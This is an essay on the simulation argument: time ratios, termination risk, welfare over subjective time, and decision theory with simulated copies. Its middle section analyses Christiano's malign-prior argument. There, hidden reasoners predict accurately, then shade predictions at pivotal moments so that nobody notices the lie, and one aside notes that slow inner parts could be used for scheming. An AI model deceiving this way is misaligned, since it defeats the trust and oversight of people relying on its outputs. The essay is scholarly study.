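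Inhabitants might still want to affect the outside world to protect the computer that runs theirs. This is less urgent if time passes much faster inside. If the simulators' sun will destroy the computer in a thousand outside years, people in a simulation where time passes a million times faster have a billion years to do something about it.

### Which clock does termination follow?

Someone who worries about termination needs to consider what would cause it, because some causes, such as wars, power cuts and budget reviews, occur at a rate set by outside time, and others don't. If these outside causes create a 10 per cent risk of termination in each outside year, and r is 1,000, the risk is about 0.01 per cent in each subjective year and about 0.4 per cent over 40 subjective years. If r is 1, the risk over the same 40 years is 98.5 per cent.

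This affects whether you should save for retirement. In the earlier example, saving cost 4 and paid 10, and the credence in being simulated was 0.3. Suppose retirement is 30 years away and the risk of termination is again 10 per cent for each outside year. If any simulation you might be in has a ratio of 1, the expected payoff is 7.1. If the ratio is 1,000, the expected payoff is 9.99, so you can ignore the risk of termination.

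The risk is much greater in slow simulations. At a ratio of 0.1, ten outside years pass in every subjective year, and the same 10 per cent risk becomes 65 per cent. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard add that the effect compounds when simulations run inside other simulations. If each level runs at a tenth of the speed of the one above it, people three levels down have a ratio of 0.001, and an 80-year life there lasts 80,000 years in base reality. Civilisations closer to base reality could rise and fall in that time, and the collapse of any of them could end every simulation below it.

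None of this applies if something inside the simulation determines when the simulators stop it. Margaret's program ends a simulation when the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program herself, however many seconds have passed outside. Jenkins's date of 2050 is also a date on our calendar. According to *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, simulators might stop once they have learned all they wanted to, and what they learn depends on what has happened inside. Tomasik suggests they might also stop because errors build up, and the more simulated years a simulation runs, the further it may drift from the history it should resemble.

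The ratio also doesn't matter if the simulators have a fixed amount of computation available. Suppose they have enough to simulate a century of our world. We get that century whether they take a day or a thousand years to run it.

Tomasik thinks that most simulations are probably short, partly because most programs on today's computers finish quickly while a few run for a very long time. The comparison is reasonable, but those run times are measured by the outside clock, so a short simulation could still last a long time for us. A program that runs for ten minutes outside lasts a week for its inhabitants if r is 1,000, and 19 years if r is one million.

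At the extreme, termination might not be a danger. Tomasik considers simulators with so much computing power that they run a whole universe from the big bang until the stars go out, and only later look at the parts that interest them. They would not stop such a simulation early, but they also would not respond to its inhabitants during their lives. He finds this very speculative, and thinks most people like us would still live in shorter simulations, perhaps started by civilisations inside the long one.

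Our survival so far is weak evidence about the ratio. Suppose you are sure that you are simulated, that the risk of the simulation ending is 10 per cent for each outside year, and that r is either 1 or 1,000. You remember 30 years of life. The chance that a simulation lasts that long is about 4 per cent if r is 1 and 99.7 per cent if r is 1,000. If you first thought the two ratios equally likely, you should now think the higher one more than 20 times as likely as the lower. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue similarly that because our world has lasted a long time, we are less likely to be many levels down, as long as its long history isn't an illusion. That condition matters because simulators could have started the simulation last week and given everyone false memories.

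### How many people can one computer simulate?

Bostrom estimates that a computer built from one planet's resources could simulate at least a million human histories every second, and Greene uses the same figure. If 100 billion people live in each history, that is 10¹⁷ lives per second.

The estimate doesn't determine the speed ratio, r. The computer could run the histories one after another, each taking a millionth of a second, or run 86.4 billion of them side by side, each taking a day. If human history is 200,000 years long, r is about 6 × 10¹⁸ in the first case and 73 million in the second, but both produce 86.4 billion histories a day. The estimate does fix the number of people running at once multiplied by r, which gives the subjective years of life that the computer produces in each outside year.

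Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard calculate that a computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the computing power that physics allows, could run about 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains in real time. It could instead run eight billion brains at a ratio of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, if signals could travel fast enough. They warn that simulating a convincing environment could take far more computing than simulating the brains, which would make the ratio much lower.

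A higher ratio of inside time to outside time produces more people only if the number running at once stays the same. At a ratio of 1,000, a simulated Earth with eight billion inhabitants produces a thousand times as many lives per outside year as it would at a ratio of 1, and needs a thousand times as much computing power.

### Should your credence follow the outside clock?

Suppose eight billion people live in base reality, and a computer simulates eight million people, for whom time passes 1,000 times faster than it does outside. At any outside moment, only about 0.1 per cent of the people alive are simulated. But in each outside year, the simulated people live through eight billion years of life in total, as many as the people in base reality. If both groups have equally long lifespans, each measured in its own time, half of all lives are simulated.

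The indifference principle supports a credence of a half, because it matches your credence to the share of people with experiences like yours who are simulated. The figure of 0.1 per cent is the chance that someone outside would pick a simulated person if they chose at random from everyone alive at that moment. It isn't your chance of being simulated, because you weren't chosen that way. Tomasik also counts subjective time when he calculates the chance of being simulated. His unit is the amount of experience in one year of a typical human life, whether that year takes 12 months outside or half a minute.

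The choice of clock can reverse a decision. The earlier act, which gains 1 in base reality and loses 99 in a simulation, is worth doing only if your credence that you're in a simulation is below 1 per cent. You would do it at a credence of 0.1 per cent but not at 50 per cent.

### Does a fast life count for less?

The same problem arises for welfare. If a simulated person has a headache for an hour and r is one million, it lasts less than four thousandths of a second outside. Is it as bad as an hour-long headache in base reality?

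Many people think subjective time is obviously the kind that matters morally. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, argues that we should measure how long a desire lasts in subjective time when we decide how much it matters. The forum post *The subject in subjective time* says that the intuition in favour of subjective time is very strong when subjective and objective time differ greatly.

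Andreas Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), where he asks what it means for a pain to feel longer. The feeling can't just be a belief about time, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it lasted five. He then considers two theories of what the feeling consists of.

On one theory, time seems to slow down when your thoughts speed up compared with events around you. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because your thoughts are moving faster compared with outside events.

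On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. This could make a pain worse if we are unconscious between frames, because extra frames would fill some of the gaps with pain. But if each frame lasts x and each gap lasts y, filling every gap multiplies the pain by only 1 + y/x. If frames and gaps are equally long, the pain can at most double. Mogensen adds that even here the pain is worse because it fills more time on the outside clock, so that clock is still the one that counts.

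These arguments, and an example that Tomasik (2011) quotes in the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*, deal with minds that run faster than their surroundings. If a mind ran a thousand times faster than a brain and saw our world through a camera, everything would look a thousand times slower. In a simulated world, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so nothing looks slow to them and their headaches feel normal.

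In Mogensen's other example, which is closer to our question, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People then use the recordings to simulate her life several times at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but each contains the same experiences and feels the same from the inside. Many people conclude that the simulated lives are equally good as far as experience goes. Mogensen rejects this because he thinks one experience can be better or worse for you than another even if you couldn't tell them apart.

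His position has a problem. Suppose simulators halve a simulation's speed by pausing the computer after every step for as long as the step took. If the pauses count as part of a headache, someone can be in pain while nothing is happening in their mind. If they don't count, pausing makes the headache no worse, whereas halving the speed by making each step take twice as long would make it twice as bad. It is hard to believe that the person's welfare depends on which method the simulators used. This doesn't refute Mogensen, who could accept that only time filled with experience matters, but it makes subjective time the more plausible measure.

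Someone who still prefers outside time should apply it only once. Suppose the act's gain of 1 in base reality is a day of pleasure, and its loss of 99 in a simulation is 99 days of pain. With eight billion unsimulated people and eight million simulated ones at a ratio of 1,000, you can either use a credence of a half that you are simulated and count the 99 days as 0.099, or use a credence of 0.1 per cent and count them in full. The two methods agree closely, and both favour the act. If you use the lower credence and also shrink the 99 days, you divide by the ratio twice and give almost no weight to the harm to simulated people.

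You may also be unsure which clock matters. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 that subjective time matters and 0.2 that outside time does. A year in a simulation with a ratio of one million then has an expected weight of about 0.8 ordinary years. A year in a simulation with a ratio of 0.001 lasts a thousand years outside, so its expected weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000, or about 201 ordinary years. Even a small credence in the outside clock could therefore make slow simulations matter most, although they are probably the rarest. This result assumes that a year in base reality is worth the same on both views, which seems natural but isn't the only way to compare them.

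## Would reasoners inside a predictor try to steer its predictions?

Speed matters to ordinary simulators because their time and hardware are limited. Computer scientists have described an ideal predictor without these limits. It makes predictions by running every possible program, and some of those programs compute whole universes. Any people in those universes would be simulated unintentionally, and they might be able to influence whoever relies on the predictions.

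The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some reasoners inside a predictor would try to steer its predictions. His is the most developed argument that simulated people would act on the world outside.

### Hypotheses weighted by length

The ideal predictor uses the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Every program that prints the data seen so far counts as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of getting exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, gives the prior probability of a sequence x as a sum over the programs p whose output starts with x:

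M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

Suppose only two programs print everything you have seen, one 500 bits long and the other 510. The shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If the shorter program predicts that the next bit will be 1 and the longer one predicts 0, the probability of a 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. Once you see the bit, you discard the program that got it wrong.

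A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, so a 500-bit program counts the same whether it finishes in a second or runs for longer than the age of the universe. A program that runs longer can even be shorter, because "repeat 10¹⁰⁰ times" takes fewer symbols than "repeat" followed by a patternless forty-digit number. Similarly, a program that computes a universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that computes only the Earth, because the universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth did.

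### How the reasoners would do it

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists several programs that could predict what somebody will type next. One computes the person and their surroundings. Another computes our whole universe and picks out the keyboard. A third computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

The third program can be the shortest even though it seems roundabout. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call up ordinary Python and write the program in that. A universe much simpler than ours might provide a similar shortcut.

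Christiano's argument then goes as follows:

- Some short programs compute universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in a few of them.
- These reasoners discover that their physics would fit into a short program. They conclude that anyone who uses the universal prior gives some weight to whatever their universe prints.
- Some of them care about other worlds. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would read as its output, and where people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
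- They pick one of those decisions and write correct predictions into the output, which keeps their program from dropping out.
- When the decision arrives, they shade the prediction to get the choice they want.

A program whose output is true at first and false later need not be longer than one whose output is always true because, as Xu points out, nobody has to write the deception into it. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the people who evolve there plan the deception.

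The reasoners' influence depends on how long their program is compared with the honest program, which computes our world and reads the data from it. Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits for our universe and 200 to pick out the right keyboard. The reasoners' program needs only 200 bits for their universe and 50 to say where to read its output, but they also have to aim at your decision. If they choose evenly among 2²⁴⁰ decisions, only 1/2²⁴⁰ of their weight reaches yours, which has the same effect as adding 240 bits. Their total is then 490 bits against 500, so they hold 99.9 per cent of the weight. If they choose among 2²⁶⁰ decisions, their total is 510 bits and they hold only 0.1 per cent.

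Reasoners inside a predictor can change your decision without holding most of the weight. Suppose you will start a project if the predictor gives it at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and the honest program gives it 95. If the reasoners' total length is three bits longer than the honest program's, they hold a ninth of the weight. If they predict certain failure, the combined forecast falls to about 84 per cent, so you don't start the project and nobody finds out that they lied.

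A theorem limits the universal prior's total error, but it doesn't prevent this steering. If the honest program is 500 bits long, the predictor's errors can add up to a loss of at most about 500 bits. An error that gives the truth a chance of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, so the theorem allows up to about 50 such errors, and the reasoners can choose when to cause them.

### Who needs fewer bits?

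The reasoners have an advantage over the honest program because they can narrow down their targets. The honest program has to distinguish your keyboard from every other place in the universe, including the inside of a star. The reasoners can ignore places where nobody makes decisions. They can also ignore predictors that use a programming language in which the reasoners' own universe takes many bits to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If so, narrowing down their targets would save the reasoners 30 to 40 bits.

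*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls this the anthropic update. It explains that the universal prior can't make this update on its own because the prior treats the data as a bare sequence, without assuming that somebody is feeding the data to a predictor. Michael Cohen, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, objects that a short program could make the same update directly, without inhabitants or lies. Christiano thinks describing the prior inside a program would usually take more bits than describing a simple universe.

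Nobody can settle this yet, because the lengths depend so much on the programming language. Xu's smallest universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Those rules take from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and that difference of 720 bits changes the weight by a factor of more than 10²¹⁶. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) reports the usual reply, which is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. But more data doesn't help against reasoners who have been right so far, because it gives no reason to prefer the honest program to theirs.

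Cohen's main objection is that the reasoners couldn't find their own output. The ideal computer that runs them computes their universe on work tapes and has a separate, write-only output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so no experiment could show the inhabitants what the computer writes there. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. In his example, a small machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. This allows 3⁸⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁸, and guessing the right one would be like making the program 127 bits longer.

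Christiano replies with a story. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics is a machine with only 22 states. It has simulated other civilisations and knows that about one in a million use such machines to define a universal prior, so it takes its simple physics as a clue. It then sends its message in as many ways as its resources allow. It controls the outcome of physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arranges matter into star-sized clumps and builds a quadrillion cameras, but never learns whether any of this worked.

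He argues that the honest program has the same difficulty, since very few simple rules for reading a universe would pick out one camera on Earth. If our physics were the Game of Life, reading a hard drive would mean tracking a tiny magnetised patch through a moving pattern of cells. The civilisation could put its message somewhere much easier to describe. It could also ignore rules that produce rubbish and satisfy many of the others at once.

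Christiano seems right that only the comparison matters, so Cohen's 127 bits don't defeat the argument by themselves. But he concedes that the camera comes earlier in history, in a world with fewer things that a simple rule could pick out by mistake. The simplest rules would start reading long before anyone evolved. A rule could instead start at a time given by a large round number, which would add little to its length, but Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reports a worry that the times when such civilisations exist may take too many bits to specify.

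### Would they care enough to try?

The reasoners have no selfish motive to steer the predictions, because nothing comes back through the output tape to reward or rescue them. Only reasoners who care about other worlds would try, and Wyeth suspects that caring about every mathematically possible universe is a philosophical mistake. Xu answers that the argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants want to steer the predictions.

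Christiano adds that a civilisation doesn't have to commit itself fully. If it makes the attempt with a probability of only one per cent, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Cohen replies that sensible people who give a goal one per cent of their concern don't choose at random, one time in a hundred, to pursue it as if nothing else mattered. He is right about individuals, but a civilisation could instead spend a small share of its resources on the attempt. Whether that would be enough depends on how many resources it needs to send a message.

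Cohen also thinks that people who believed a predictor was running their world would vote to keep it running. The predictor discards their program as soon as its output is wrong, so he regards a deliberate lie as suicide. This argument assumes that the predictor stops running discarded programs and that the world exists nowhere else. If the same universe also exists as base reality, its people go on living after the predictor discards the program, and they lose only their influence. A person unsure which is true would still have a reason for caution.

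Finding the right decisions would also take computing power, because the reasoners would have to simulate other universes in detail on computers that could be making life better at home. Xu replies that the amount of computing needed is roughly fixed, so the reasoners could spread it over many targets. That helps only if one study of other worlds is useful for many decisions. If each decision depends on precise historical details, the reasoners may need a separate, computationally demanding simulation for each.

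Even if many civilisations tried, their efforts might cancel out, because for every group that wants you to build a bridge, another may want you not to. Xu gives two reasons to doubt this. First, weight falls so quickly with length that a single universe could dominate. A universe 20 bits simpler than its nearest rival has about a million times as much weight. Second, equal rivals could share the influence. If 100 of them each had a one per cent chance of acting on a given decision, each could expect a hundredth of the influence.

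Sharing by chance would work only moderately well. If the rivals choose independently, one acts on 37 per cent of decisions, nobody acts on another 37 per cent, and two or more clash on the remaining 26 per cent. They would do better by agreeing who acts, and Christiano expects them to bargain. Wyeth doubts that bargaining would be easy, because the rivals might find it hard to reason about one another. Cancellation therefore looks like a partial defence, and it fails whenever one group is much simpler than the rest.

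### Charging for running time

One way to reduce the reasoners' influence is to penalize programs for their running time. In Schmidhuber's speed prior, as Xu describes it, the penalty is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a program that takes 10¹² steps gets about 40 bits of penalty for time, and one that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps gets about 332.

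Suppose our two universe programs are 500 and 490 bits long, counting the bits that specify the reasoners' aim, and a third program is a rule of thumb that fits the data but is 700 bits long. The table uses invented running times.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus time charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 700 | 10¹² | 740 |
| Honest universe | 500 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 832 |
| Reasoners' universe | 490 | 10¹⁰⁶ | 842 |

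The reasoners win by 10 bits when there is no penalty for running time. Adding the penalty makes the rule of thumb win by 92 bits. The reasoners then also score worse than the honest universe, because they run a million times longer. They need that time to evolve, learn their physics and study other worlds.

Penalizing computation time does not remove the danger entirely. Running a million times longer adds only 20 bits to the penalty, so reasoners in a simple enough universe would still beat the honest hypothesis. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain slower parts. For example, a quick search for a neural network may find a slow one, and the time that network wastes could instead be used for scheming.

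Vanessa Kosoy, in a review below Xu's post, thinks a speed prior would not solve the problem. She expects it to arise for any powerful AI that favours simple explanations, defines its hypotheses by what it will itself observe, and can work out what simulators in other universes would want. Such an AI looks for an explanation of why it has its particular point of view, and "somebody simulated me to influence my decision" could be a simple one.

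### Should program length affect your credence?

Leuenberger uses the universal prior to revise the simulation argument. Instead of counting simulated and unsimulated minds equally, he weights each one by the programs that would pick it out from a complete description of the universe. If there are S simulated and R unsimulated minds, with average weights v and w, the chance of being simulated is

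Sv / (Sv + Rw)

If there are a thousand simulated minds for each unsimulated one, equal weights give a 0.999 chance that you are simulated. If picking out a mind on a computer takes 10 bits more than picking out one in a brain, the chance falls to 0.49. If it takes 20 bits more, the chance is about 0.001, and if it takes 10 bits fewer, the chance is 0.999999. Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three alternatives are a false trilemma, because simulations might be numerous but have so little weight that we are probably not in one.

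Length is an odd basis for weighting. In the earlier junk-DNA example, you wouldn't lower your credence that you're a carrier because carriers live at addresses that take longer to write down. A defender could answer that we need some weighting anyway if the universe is infinite, but nobody can calculate v and w, and we have no good reason to think one is larger. Leuenberger also applies the weights to welfare, and concludes that we could fully exploit artificial minds if we built them on hardware that gave them almost no weight. That conclusion seems like a reason to reject the weighting.

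In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai uses program length to reach the opposite conclusion, that simulations would dominate. Suppose two universes have the same laws, and a civilisation in one runs a trillion simulations of a planet in the other. Locating any one of these simulations takes about as many bits as locating the original planet. Together, the trillion hypotheses then have about as much weight as a single hypothesis that is 40 bits shorter. A predictor on the original planet should therefore assign a high probability to somebody interfering with its world. That probability stays high even when nothing happens, because the simulators can keep replacing the simulations they have changed with untouched ones.

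Wyeth thinks the predictor would eventually learn otherwise, because simulators would interfere at pivotal moments, which take few bits to describe, and such moments must become rarer over time. He accepts that the fear could still influence decisions for many years. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, goes further than either of them, claiming that a more general argument can replace the part about the universal prior. If so, people can't dismiss the problem just because nobody can build the ideal predictor.

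### Does any real predictor work like this?

No computer can calculate the universal prior, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) thinks this undermines Christiano's story. The reasoners live in a computable universe, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the real prior. They could influence its predictions, but they couldn't foresee what those predictions would be used for. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence its predictions, because practical predictors favour fast programs and would give hardly any weight to a universe that is slow to compute.

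If their universe is one of the predictor's hypotheses, they also can't fully simulate the predictor without simulating themselves. That simulation runs more slowly than they do, so it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output only after that moment has passed for them.

A reply below the post compares the reasoners to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess which signals the government will trust and exploit them without building a second government to experiment on. The comparison is a fair answer to the loop, because the reasoners may need only a rough forecast. It is less convincing about the exact sequence of bits they must match before the decision, because a single mistake there removes them.

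We also can't assume that a practical predictor will end up agreeing with the ideal one. Neth argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge. *Some problems with making induction benign* extends Christiano's worry to neural networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life, but a network that could simulate the Game of Life is still very far from containing a world with scientists in it. Wyeth changed his mind about whether the argument makes sense and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but he still guesses that the universal prior is probably not dangerous in practice.

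If you suspect that you live inside a predictor, you can do little about it. Christiano's civilisation starts with a complete theory of its physics, which we don't yet have, and then does a billion billion years of research. Cohen advises people who want their world to keep matching the data to carry on as normal. If he did want to influence whoever might be watching, he would try to show by his own life that people benefit from being virtuous, though he thinks this is very unlikely to work.

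## Does your choice also settle what your copies do?

A predictor could find out what a particular person will do by simulating that person and watching, without running every possible program. The simulated copy's choice may then matter more than the person's own.

### A simulated chooser and two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you see a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is nearly always right has already examined you, and put the million in the opaque box only if they expected you to take that box alone.

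Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually leave with $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that whether to take one box or both depends on how the predictor works. The predictor might sort people into groups, for example by what they read or which church they attend, and look up what each group usually does. Neal thinks you should then take both boxes. But this method couldn't make anyone right 9,999 times in 10,000. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail to be that accurate. If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, as Neal assumes, you can't tell whether you are the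 real chooser or the simulated one.

Your choice now has a causal effect in both cases. If you are real, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are simulated, it makes the predictor put $1 million in the real chooser's box. With a credence of a half in each, the expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So a causal decision theorist should take one box. They would do the same at any credence in being simulated above one in 1,001.

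An evidential decision theorist also takes one box but, if the simulation is perfect, values doing so at $999,000, twice as much as a causal decision theorist does. The causal calculation includes only the effect of your own choice, whichever chooser you are. The evidential calculation also counts your choice as favorable evidence about what the other chooser does. So a causal decision theorist can reach the profitable answer without believing that their choice settles what their copy does.

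All this assumes that the simulated chooser cares about the real chooser's money. The simulated chooser will never spend any of it, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice. If you would care about nothing as a simulation, you should choose as if you were real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. But if your credence that you are simulated is a half, causal decision theory recommends taking one box as long as your simulated self would value a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent.

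Neal thinks it would be bizarre to have no concern for someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to yours, especially when you can't be sure that you aren't that person. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, since you care about your future self, who also differs from you. But it can be coherent, because people can care about their future selves for continuing their present lives, and the real chooser doesn't continue the simulated chooser's life. Even so, most people would do a near-duplicate a favour if they lost nothing by it, and a simulated chooser loses nothing by taking one box.

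Neal sets aside the possibility that a predictor who can simulate you this well has invented the whole situation, so that there is no real chooser and no money. That possibility wouldn't change the decision, because you would then gain or lose nothing whichever option you chose.

### Predictors who simulate you only sometimes

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they decide at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, they simulate you and fill the box only if your simulated self takes one box. Someone who could commit beforehand would take one box, which pays an average of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

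Once you are facing the boxes, it is unclear how confident you should be that you are simulated. Heads produces one chooser and tails produces two. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure: an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and makes her forget the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, "halfers" say she should give heads a probability of a half, because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say a third, because we should expect only a third of awakenings to follow heads. In the predictor's case, halfers give a probability of a quarter to being the simulated chooser, and thirders give a third.

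Both would take one box at the usual stakes. Now put $400,000 in the transparent box. Committing to one box beforehand is still better, at $750,000 against $650,000. A causal decision theorist who is a thirder agrees:

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,700

A causal decision theorist who is a halfer calculates the expected gain from taking one box instead of both as a quarter of $1,000,000 minus three quarters of $400,000, which is −$50,000, and so takes both. Causal decision theorists who want to do what they would have committed to should therefore be thirders. Cooper and colleagues start from a result by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, who showed that when other people's choices depend on yours only through exact copies, a causal thirder can always accept the policy that was best beforehand.

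A causal thirder can also accept much worse policies. Neal imagines a predictor who simulates you three times and predicts whatever the majority of the simulations choose. There are then four of you, and your chance of being the real one is a quarter. Suppose you expect the other three to take both boxes. If you are a simulation, taking a single box won't change the majority, so you have no causal reason to do it. All four of you take both boxes, and the real one gets $1,000.

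Expecting everyone to take one box doesn't work perfectly either. No single choice changes the majority, so you might as well take the extra $1,000 in case you are real. Neal calculates that the best policy is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. This earns the real chooser eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The policy is also stable, because at that probability a causal decision theorist has no reason to prefer either choice.

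A causal decision theorist considers changing one choice while the others stay fixed, so four causal decision theorists can get stuck at $1,000. Someone who reasons at the policy level avoids this by considering a change to all four choices together.

Cooper and colleagues extend their method to people who reason like you but simulate nobody. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to decide whether to betray the other, and Theodora has to decide twice. If Dorothea imagines that Theodora runs three simulations of her before each decision, she can reach the policy she would have committed to. She then gives a probability of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. The defence of this odd belief is that if something is certain to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy.

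But Dorothea has no evidence that anything in her twin's head is having her experiences, so she would be unwise to use the 6/7 for any other purpose. The number seems to be a device for getting the right answer, which she could also get directly by reasoning about policies. And in some cases where tiny changes in Dorothea's policy could abruptly change Theodora's behaviour, no reasonable credence would lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy.

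### Which one am I, or what should we all do?

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) suggests deciding without asking which copy you are. He thinks neither halfers nor thirders can win their argument. If you repeat the Sleeping Beauty experiment many times, heads comes up in half the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings, and nothing about probability determines which to count. Your credence alone also doesn't determine what you should do, because a halfer who uses evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as a thirder who uses causal decision theory.

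His anthropic decision theory uses only facts that both sides accept: the coin is fair, the copies are identical and will choose alike, and they have certain values. From these, you work out which choice would have the best results if every copy made it.

To apply this to simulations, suppose simulators toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, there is only one of you, in base reality. If it lands tails, there are also 999 exact copies of you in simulations. You and any copies each have the machine from the first section, which gives three days of pleasure if you are in base reality or one day of pain if you are in a simulation. The table shows the expected value of switching it on.

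| How you decide | Chance of being simulated | Expected value, in days |
|---|---|---|
| As a halfer who asks "which one am I?" | 0.4995 | 1.002 |
| As a thirder who asks "which one am I?" | 0.998 | −0.992 |
| For all copies, caring about their average welfare | not needed | 1.002 |
| For all copies, caring about their total welfare | not needed | −496.5 |

Someone who cares about the average switches the machine on, as the halfer does, while someone who cares about the total leaves it off, as the thirder does. So for this decision, the apparent disagreement about probability is a disagreement about how much the copies' welfare matters. This question didn't arise in the first section's version of the machine, where you knew exactly how many copies there were.

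Armstrong supports the theory with principles that don't mention credences. One is that people can commit themselves to a later decision, unless they will have forgotten it or will want something different by then. Sleeping Beauty can therefore decide on Sunday what to do when she wakes. Another is that if two problems involve identical people, choices, consequences and probabilities, the people should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about. The second principle extends Beauty's decision to people who had no earlier chance to commit themselves, such as the inhabitants of a simulation that started this morning with false memories.

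The theory is least helpful to selfish people. If identical copies each want everything for themselves, their wishes conflict, so no policy is simply best for the group. Armstrong says that selfishness has no clear definition in these cases, and that two ways of defining it lead to different decisions. The theory also doesn't tell you what to expect. You could know the best policy for a thousand copies and still not know whether you will be in pain tomorrow.

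This reasoning also works best for exact copies, and an ancestor simulation might not contain any exact copies of you. For people who are merely similar, Armstrong uses beliefs about how their decisions are linked, which come true if everyone holds them. For example, if everyone believes that either all of them will cooperate or none will, and acts on this, they all cooperate. This seems workable for people who know how the others reason, but it is much harder to rely on when the others may live in simulations of different centuries or may not exist.

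### When choosing creates the copies

The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by a writer called pallas, describes a choice that determines how many copies of you there are. You can press "sim" or "not sim". If you are the original, "sim" pays $10 and "not sim" pays $9, but "sim" also makes a computer simulate a thousand copies of you facing what looks like the same choice. If you are a copy, "sim" pays $2 and "not sim" pays $1, and neither button starts more simulations. The original and the copies each care only about their own money.

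Pressing "sim" pays a dollar more whoever you are, so a causal decision theorist presses it. An evidential decision theorist notices that if they press "sim" they are almost certainly a copy, and can expect

($10 + 1,000 × $2) / 1,001 ≈ $2.01

If they press "not sim", they know that they are the original and will get $9. So they press "not sim".

One commenter compares this refusal to erasing the evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect fewer disasters without changing the climate. The comparison is a strong objection here because the original loses a dollar by refusing, and a thousand people who would each have received $2 never exist. The only gain is a more favorable belief about one's own position. Greene's Margaret had a better reason to refuse, because each simulated Margaret who ran the program lost something by running it.

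Policy-level reasoning gives different answers depending on what the policy is meant to maximize. An original who could commit beforehand and cared only about their own money would choose "sim", because $10 is more than $9. Someone who cared about the total would also choose it, because the total would be $2,010 rather than $9. Only someone who cared about the average would refuse.

### Should a society promise to run kind simulations?

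Another commenter on the post suggested that our society could commit itself to running ancestor simulations whose inhabitants wake up in a pleasant afterlife when they seem to die. Doing so would arguably make it more likely that we will have such an afterlife ourselves. A later forum post, *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, develops the idea, proposing an afterlife that is very long but finite. Its title refers to Calvinists who try to live like the saved even though they believe God has already chosen whom to save, much as some people take one box after the predictor has filled it. The post suggests that people who find this reasoning natural may build the simulations, since many of them want to see their loved ones again.

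If you learn that other people are building millions of kind simulations, you should become somewhat more confident that you are in one, because you have learned that civilisations sometimes build them. This requires no unusual decision theory, and it applies even to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The controversial step is building such simulations yourself in order to gain evidence that you are in one.

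A causal decision theorist would not count that as a reason, because a commitment made now can't cause anyone to have simulated us. It can only help the future people we simulate, so it is worth making only if we care about them and it is a good way to help them.

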